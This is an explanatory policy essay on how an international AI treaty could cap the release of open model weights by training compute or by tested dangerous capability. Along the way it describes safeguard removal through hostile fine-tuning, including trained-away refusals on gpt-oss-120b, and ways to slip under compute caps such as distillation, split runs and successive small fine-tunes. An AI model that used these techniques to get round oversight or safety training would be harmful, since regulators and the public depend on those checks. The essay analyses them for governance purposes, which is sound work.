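# Compute-based and capability-based caps on open-weight AI release in an international treaty

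## Open weights, training compute and what a release cap restricts

An international treaty on advanced AI could include a release cap, which would forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a set limit for anyone to download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The two main options are a compute cap, which sets the limit by the amount of computation used in training, and a capability cap, which sets it by the level of dangerous ability, for example in cyberattack or biology, that testers look for in the finished model. No treaty today caps release by either method.

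### Weights, downloads and hosted services

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model does well at its task. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running a model of that size takes a good deal of specialised hardware.

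Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, whether or not the developer also publishes code and training data. People often loosely call such models "open source", but most come without the data or the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They treat openness as a spectrum, but count publishing the weights alone as an open release. A treaty can sensibly do the same, since someone who wants to misuse a model needs its weights but not its training data.

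The usual alternative is a hosted service, in which the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API). Moonshot did both with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot put the model on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. It published them on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, Moonshot could cut off any customer who abused the model. Now anyone with a copy can run it without Moonshot's knowledge. A release cap that covered K3.1 Pro would have allowed the API launch but forbidden the release of the weights.

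*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A company that hosts its model can detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a hole, control who has access, and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these abilities for that model once it publishes the weights. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

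Many users want this independence from the developer. They can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear when the provider revises its products. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs direct access to weights. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make it easier to adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect, and let security teams inspect and modify their defensive tools. A release cap removes these benefits for every model above the line, so setting the line too low does harm.

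### Training compute and capability evaluations

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the computation that went into training a model. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, measures the speed of a chip.) For language models there is a good rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

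The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Processing the token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

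Kimi K3 and many other recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, meaning they use only some of their weights to process each token. The formula counts only those active weights, so a model's download size is a poor guide to its training compute. Developers can still estimate training compute before training starts, which is a large part of its appeal as a treaty threshold, but it measures capability only indirectly.

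A capability evaluation directly measures what a model can do, using structured tests in which testers try to draw out its full ability. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with deliberate vulnerabilities. The model has to break in and work through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers allow the model 100 million tokens per run and average the number of steps it completes over ten runs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, kept pace with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

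A stall may mean that the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or that it lost track of a long plan. The simulated network also had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-protected real one. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models for the test, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Under a capability cap, a model that scored below the limit because of weak testing would be cleared for release.

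### Why cap release as well as training

Under a release cap, a developer may still train a model above the threshold, use it and sell hosted access to it, as long as the weights stay private. A training cap is stricter because it forbids training models above a stated threshold, which also prevents their release. Most published treaty drafts cap training, at various thresholds, and so limit release indirectly.

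A training cap alone, however, leaves developers free to publish any model they train below the cap. This gap is widest in treaties that set up a joint project, an international body that would be the only one allowed to train the most capable models. Outside firms may still build less capable models under such a treaty, a category that could be broad.

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty reserves training above 10^26 FLOP for the joint project and adds a release cap at 10^25. A firm that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP may publish its weights. A firm that trains the equivalent of Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, may sell access to it but may not publish the weights. Nobody outside the joint project may train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Without the release cap, outside firms could publish the weights of even the best model they can lawfully train.

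One reason to want that middle band is that the same model is more dangerous in open form. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set the warning levels in pre-release tests more conservatively for open weights, because a hosted service has safeguards and access controls that reduce some of the risk. A training compute threshold that is tolerable for hosted models may therefore be too high for open ones.

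The other reason is that open weights make it easier to cheat on the training cap. Tse and colleagues count it as a benefit that other developers can save compute, money and time by building on open weights, but someone who plans to break the cap gets the same saving. If firms publish models trained just under the cap, a violator can download one and then only has to pay for and hide the extra training.

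A release cap can also bind the joint project. The project is exempt from the training cap by design, so without a further rule the treaty would allow it to publish the most capable weights in existence. A body with many member states will face pressure to share what it builds, and it would be odd to let the project decide for itself whether to publish.

Negotiators could instead set a single limit for hosted and open models, low enough that every model under it is safe to publish. A single rule is easier to write, but this one would ban hosted models that pose little danger merely because their open versions would pose more, and the firms that sell them would presumably fight it. A release cap on its own restricts too little, because it does nothing about accidents inside a laboratory, theft of the weights, or misuse by the developer itself.

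### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a release cap would restrict in practice depends on how good open models already are. Several groups measure this as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open model matching it. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to about seven months, largely because the groups measure different things.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in overall ability. It takes each open model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model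 comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier open flagships had similar launch-day lags, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

The research group Epoch AI gets a similar overall figure from its own index. In May 2026 it calculated that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

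In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated four to seven months, a range that combines two results for the older GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its estimates open models were catching up.

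Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so Epoch AI's later and longer figure does not show that open models have since fallen further behind. The figure could partly reflect a jump in frontier capability, though. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July result did not indicate whether open models would repeat those gains.

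Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. Maier describes how Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. A model can therefore be three months behind overall and further behind in the skill that a capability cap would test.

All these estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private, probably because developers tune their models to the public tests or the questions leak into the training data. Raschka also notes that closed-model laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, so open models are probably further behind the best models in existence than behind the best models on sale.

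AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A release cap would lengthen that time for models above the cap if everyone able to build such models complied. The lag is currently short, and a model half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each.

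Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A release cap near the current frontier would therefore restrict Chinese firms first, and it probably wouldn't work without China's agreement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American announcement uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean that the talks cover only some future system. Stan (2026),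 in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which is discouraging for anyone hoping it will lead to a treaty.

Expectations for November were a little more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful groundwork for a capability cap, though nobody presented it that way.

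Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they settled differ. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most far-reaching account is BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but it comes from a news aggregator and is weak evidence for a new commitment.

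Neither government has announced a limit on training or on publishing weights. The incident channel has no public definition of an incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), so it is unclear whether either side would use it to warn the other that a dangerous model had become available for download.

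## Caps set by training compute

Four detailed proposals from researchers and campaigners would ban AI training above a fixed number of FLOP. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

The strictest proposed cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

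In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes banning training runs above 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote it, and requiring reports of runs above 10^25. He would also limit the running of any model to 10^20 FLOP per second. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, uses the same two training thresholds, but would require a licence above 10^25 and have all frontier development done through a joint project.

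The fourth figure is less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in the published proposals and lists *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as proposing a ban at 10^25 FLOP. But the 2025 paper's discussion of thresholds gives 10^25 only as an example of a figure that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the 2026 reading deserves some weight.

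| Proposal | Bans training above | Lower line | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22: approval and monitoring | Over the ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it | None listed | Under the ban |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25: licence | Under both lines |
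| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25: report | Under both lines |

MIRI deliberately set its limit slightly below the state of the art as of August 2025. Earlier arms control treaties also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### Counting the operations

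The rule of thumb for language models, 6 × active weights × training tokens, works well for DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from which DeepSeek made R1. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10^24 for V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1.

The formula works badly for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in 2025. The model uses only about 5.1 billion weights per token, so OpenAI would have needed more than 160 trillion tokens to reach 5 × 10^24 FLOP under the formula, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used. The estimate is easier to explain from chip time. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That comes to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed and 5 × 10^24 at two thirds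 of full speed. Presumably, either much of the computation was of kinds the formula leaves out, or the chips ran well below two thirds of full speed. A treaty has to specify which method to use, because a developer near the cap will choose the one that gives the lower number.

A treaty that caps training compute also has to specify what an operation is. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer digits, and developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. *An International Agreement* counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not lower the count. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, an earlier draft, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition leaves unclear whether most of today's training would count.

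During reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten answers for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, all of which a count of the training steps alone would miss. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run. That probably covers generation too, though a developer could argue otherwise.

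In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed counting only pre-training, the large initial run on general data. They argued that the known statistical relationship between compute and performance applies to pre-training, and that developers repeat later stages too often to keep recounting. They also argued that those stages usually added only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). The EU's AI Act suggests also counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. The 1% figure dates from before reasoning models such as R1, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a cap that ignored later stages would now leave a large loophole.

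**Synthetic data and distillation.** In distillation, a developer has a large model write training material for a smaller one, which can then pick up some of the larger model's ability. Suppose a laboratory uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model on text from a closed model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. MIRI defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's own weights, so the larger model's training does not seem to count, and the new model falls just below the ban's threshold. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* adds the compute used to train the larger model, for a total above 10^26 FLOP.

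Aguirre's rule is harder to evade but also harder to comply with. A laboratory may not know how much compute went into someone else's closed model, and much of the text on the web now comes from AI systems. Aguirre stops the count where a person has significantly changed the material, and leaves out discarded trial models. Both exceptions would need detailed definitions before anyone could apply them consistently.

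Later fine-tuning matters most for open weights, since anyone can continue training a published model. *Keep the Future Human* counts every later round of training toward the model's original total. MIRI's draft, as written, limits each further run on an older model to 10^23 FLOP but doesn't limit the total across runs, so successive users could each add a little under 10^22 FLOP without reporting anything. A cumulative count would prevent this in principle, but somebody would have to keep a training history for every altered copy, and people who download weights have no reason to do so.

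### Declaring a run and moving the line

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the government of the country hosting a training run above 10^22 FLOP must declare it before it starts by sending the agreement's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and they check that the developer uses only methods from an approved list. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

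That gives each power a veto over fairly small projects in the other's territory. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 16 H100 chips about a week, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. An earlier version of the text, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, was more lenient. It counted a project as approved if the agency didn't reply within thirty days, unless the agency asked for more time.

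Aguirre puts more of the duty on companies, which would register runs above 10^25 FLOP in a national database. They would at first report good-faith quarterly estimates, and later totals that the chips certify cryptographically. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want chips to count the compute, but they warn that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay under a chip's limit.

A treaty must also let someone change the cap. Under MIRI's proposal, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so a lasting reduction would need both governments' approval. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency would agree the limits with the member states and could raise or lower the cap.

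Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel adjust the compute threshold, guided by broad capability evaluations. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any before it, the panel would lower the threshold to match. They don't trust such evaluations to set the ban itself, because a test cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of. Even for adjusting the threshold, they recommend a substantial safety margin.

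### What the proposals would do about published weights

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using the ones whose weights are already public. They instead limit further training to 10^23 FLOP, to stop people making large improvements to these models. This limit is tight, since their rough figures for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 differ by 10^24 FLOP, and even a tenth of that would reach it.

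MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement's fifteen articles lists no rule on publishing weights. A developer could therefore publish a new model trained lawfully with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, unless the inspectors made keeping the weights private a condition of approval. The draft lets inspectors demand changes to a training run but doesn't mention this condition.

Closed models that already exist are a bigger problem. The training limits apply only to new runs, so they would not stop a company from publishing an existing closed model a hundred times over the threshold the day after the agreement took effect. By MIRI's count, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and there are presumably many more now. A release cap would close this gap if it covered every model published after the agreement took effect, regardless of when it was trained.

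Al Ramiah and colleagues propose model locking, which comes closer to regulating release directly. Specialised chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and the developer could test the model but not run it elsewhere or publish usable weights until an oversight body supplied a key. Release would then need permission regardless of how much compute the developer had used. The chips don't exist yet, and they cite an estimate that developing them would take one to five years of research. Locking also wouldn't affect weights already in circulation.

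Aguirre's ban covers operation as well as training, so nobody could lawfully run a downloaded model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. General and capable models below the cap would need an approved safety case before deployment, meaning a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. Keep the Future Human does not exempt open-weight models and tells assessors to assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. A safety case for an open model therefore could not rely on the model having been trained to refuse harmful requests, which for many models would amount to a capability-based cap on release.

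According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* proposes a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold. On its face, this would cover a person who downloads an open model and makes it better at some task, however little compute that takes. A licensing office would probably struggle to detect such modifications.

### Where the open models of 2026 fall

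R1's training compute was four times MIRI's threshold and gpt-oss-120b's was five times, but both were well under all the other thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeded both MIRI's threshold and the 10^25 threshold. If negotiators had set the cap at 10^27 FLOP in 2024, all three developers could have released their models as they did.

For newer models, simple bounds are mostly enough to show which caps a model exceeds. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, crosses 10^24 FLOP if it uses more than 5.6 billion weights per token, 10^25 if it uses more than 56 billion, and 10^27 only if it uses more than 5.6 trillion.

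Even if Moonshot had used all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's weights for every token, which it did not, pre-training would have needed about 60 trillion tokens to reach 10^27 FLOP. Assuming 30 trillion training tokens, K3 would have to use less than about 0.2% of its weights per token to stay under 10^24 FLOP, and less than about 2%, or 56 billion, to stay under 10^25. It is least clear which side of the 10^25 threshold K3 falls on. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5% of its weights per token, and at that share K3 would take roughly 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. A sparser design or a smaller dataset could bring K3 below 10^25, but reinforcement learning could then raise the total above it.

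The other leading open models of late 2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo, are very likely also above 10^24, since few competitive models are small enough to stay under it. A ban at 10^24 would cover practically every open model near the frontier, while a ban at 10^27 would probably cover none. Which models a ban at 10^25 would cover depends on the rules for counting compute.

### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

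Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year. To keep covering the same ability, a line that starts at L must after t years fall to

L / 3^t

so 10^25 FLOP becomes 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, after three years. If negotiators leave the line alone, a model trained just under 10^25 at the end of those three years will be as capable as one that would take 2.7 × 10^26 today.

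MIRI's lower thresholds weaken in the same way. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, or 27 days on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. In a little over four years it would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and a developer could then reach it without telling anyone.

The threefold rate is an average over past progress, and other estimates are close to it. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a performance that needed 10^25 FLOP would need 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. A rough check on language models gives a similar rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 beat it on most tests 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, a fall of nearly threefold a year.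 The rate would be higher if one allowed for V3 being the better model.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a treaty body would have had little warning. Planning on a steady threefold gain each year would therefore be unwise. If the gain were tenfold a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within three years.

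As the threshold is lowered, it covers more ordinary laboratories, and hidden facilities become harder to find because a violation requires less hardware. Heim and Koessler add that regulators might have good reason to raise a threshold if the models just above it prove harmless or if society gets better at defending itself.

Treaty bodies also move slowly. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock would leave the cap unchanged while models trained within it keep getting more capable. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction into the text and require a vote to stop it, so that the cap would keep tightening during a deadlock.

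MIRI's main response is to slow the drift by restricting research. Its draft covers work on training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or greatly reduce the compute they require, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this research into a controlled class, which governments monitor, and a banned class, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about this restriction but see no way to do without it, because the drift would eventually bring dangerous training within reach of consumer computers.

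This part of the proposal would affect open developers in a way that a release cap would not. DeepSeek published V3's weights and a detailed account of how it trained the model so cheaply. Under MIRI's draft, a developer might be free to publish the weights of a small model but not the paper explaining its training method.

Scher and colleagues think the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They also point to American law on nuclear secrets, which has restricted publication since 1946. But a new idea about algorithms is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant. The small number of experts would also matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves, and they already do a growing share of it at the leading laboratories.

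### The floating line in the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The compute threshold adjusted to open models, and published weights were exempt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

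*The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the rule exempted not only published models but also any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, since an adversary has no reason to steal a weaker model than the one it can download. The exemption therefore expanded each time a developer anywhere published a more powerful model than the previous best, so a strong Chinese release could free American closed models from licensing.

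A separate allowance kept models built on published weights exempt if the additional training used at most 10^25 operations or, under an alternative test, added at most 10% to the original training compute. The 10^25 limit is more than twice the estimated compute for all of R1's training.

This makes sense for export controls, which are meant to protect secrets, because there is no point in guarding something already public. In a release cap, a similar clause would let each permitted release raise the limit for the next one. Any cap that compares new models with existing ones has to address this problem. The clause also depended on a judgement about which model was more "powerful", so it added a comparison of abilities to a rule based on compute.

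### Is compute a good enough proxy?

In 2024 the researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so thresholds written into law would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds. They defended compute as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a developer who reduces it to stay under the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small companies, since training costs rise with compute.

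Later evidence supports Hooker's doubt that a fixed threshold stays useful for long. R1 competed with the best closed models of its day using less than half the training compute of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and reinforcement learning has since made training compute harder to define. LawAI warned in comments on a draft California report that fixed numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) raises the same doubt about laws that define AI models by FLOP. Heim and Koessler thought the relationship between compute and risk might shift gradually, but another advance like the transformer would shift it abruptly.

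The narrower claim that compute is useful for deciding which models to examine has held up better. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more general and capable models still took larger training runs, and no other measure is available so early at so little cost.

The proposed replacements mostly give up that advantage. According to the critical essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Anthropic has proposed moving from a compute threshold to a capability test as training gets cheaper. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models. That may suit domestic rules on how laboratories manage risk, but it leaves a gap for open weights, because a small firm can download a large firm's model, make it more dangerous and publish the result.

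Heim and Koessler's defence does not extend to a permanent ban based on compute alone. They wrote that compute should generally not determine which restrictions a model ultimately faces, but they accepted precautionary restrictions that regulators can lift if they prove unnecessary. A release cap could meet that condition if it stopped developers from releasing the weights of models above the compute threshold until someone had examined the models.

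Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability, but they use FLOP because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. That is a strong reason to base a training cap on compute but a much weaker reason to base a release cap on it, because people can test a model by the time its developer wants to publish it.

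## Caps set by tests of dangerous capability

A capability cap restricts the release of a model's weights based on tests of what the model can do. The parties to the treaty choose which harms to cover and set a forbidden level of ability for each. When a developer wants to publish a model, testers measure its abilities and a treaty body compares the results with the forbidden levels. The developer must keep the weights private if the model reaches a forbidden level, and may publish them otherwise.

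Large AI companies already apply a similar procedure to their own products. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, reports in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds have become the most common kind in their safety policies. Companies mostly measure capability rather than risk because AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. With such a record, they could in principle limit risk directly, as aviation regulators do when they set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

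A company cannot add filters or restrict access after it publishes a model's weights, so a threshold for open models has to determine whether the company may publish them at all.

### Choosing the harms and stating the line

Nearly all AI companies' published safety policies set thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Some testers cover more dangers. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) includes manipulation of people and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues, citing a lack of evidence, leave loss of control off their list of dangers that open release makes worse. Leaving it off seems optimistic, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model that misbehaves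 but cannot withdraw every copy of a published one.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed red lines under which no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Neither statement proposes a rule on publishing weights. The Beijing red lines would apply to both hosted and open models, and if governments enforced them literally, a release cap would be unnecessary in those fields.

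Many proposed red lines also concern how people use AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as well as human rights and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Testing a model's weights cannot show whether somebody will later put the model in charge of a power grid, so a release cap can only use red lines about what a model can do.

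Capability thresholds usually start out vague. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a shared concern about models that could give non-experts significantly more help in creating biological threats than other resources do. OpenAI's version is "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors". To make this measurable, someone has to decide who counts as a novice, what help the novice would have had anyway, what task can safely stand in for the real threat, and how much improvement is too much.

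Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) settled all but the last of these in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their novices had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques, and the comparison group had the internet but no AI. The stand-in was a sequence of three tasks ending in the production of a harmless laboratory virus, and they counted how many people in each group completed it. A treaty could adopt this design and forbid release if, say, novices with the model succeeded more than twice as often as novices without it.

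Trials like this take months, so developers mostly give the model a set of questions and compare its score with those of human experts. For one such test, OpenAI had 12 biologists with doctorates answer 52 questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, and used the 80th-percentile expert score as its warning level. A treaty could prohibit the release of any model that reached that score. Such a test is much quicker than a trial, but it measures what the model knows, and a novice may not be able to use that knowledge.

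In cybersecurity, a vague line might be "able to carry out a serious attack on its own". The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how companies map the paths from an AI ability to extreme damage, then build tests for the abilities along those paths. AISI's simulated corporate network, which has a chain of 32 steps, is one such test. A treaty could ban the release of any model that completes an average of 20 or more steps over ten runs of 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11, so it would fall below this cap.

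A cap that covers only models able to carry out a complete cyberattack by themselves would miss models that mainly help human attackers. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself but could help users find and exploit vulnerabilities. A cap on cyber ability probably needs a separate threshold for helping human attackers, with its own test.

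### Testing what people will actually download

Downloaded weights do not include the filters that screen a hosted model's requests and answers, so testers have to run an open-weight candidate without those filters.

Testers also have to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI has a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, on which it puts expert performance at roughly 20%. Its open model gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the model scored higher than the experts. A capability cap based on tests of the model as released would have relied on the score of zero.

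Few people can do this kind of retraining well. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the altered version online for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore consider testing after hostile fine-tuning necessary before open release, and want testers to have full access to the weights. The tests would also cover other kinds of tampering, such as merging the model with another or directly editing its weights.

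Simulated tampering raises the lower bound on the harm a model could do. They write that it gives a tighter upper bound, but a better attacker might still get more out of the same weights.

A treaty therefore has to specify the attacker. Otherwise, two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one spent $10,000 on fine-tuning and the other spent $1 million. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers both state and non-state attackers and separates high-skill from low-skill ones. Zhang would describe attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and would have developers write the description before testing, as medical researchers do with their analysis plans. This would also make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

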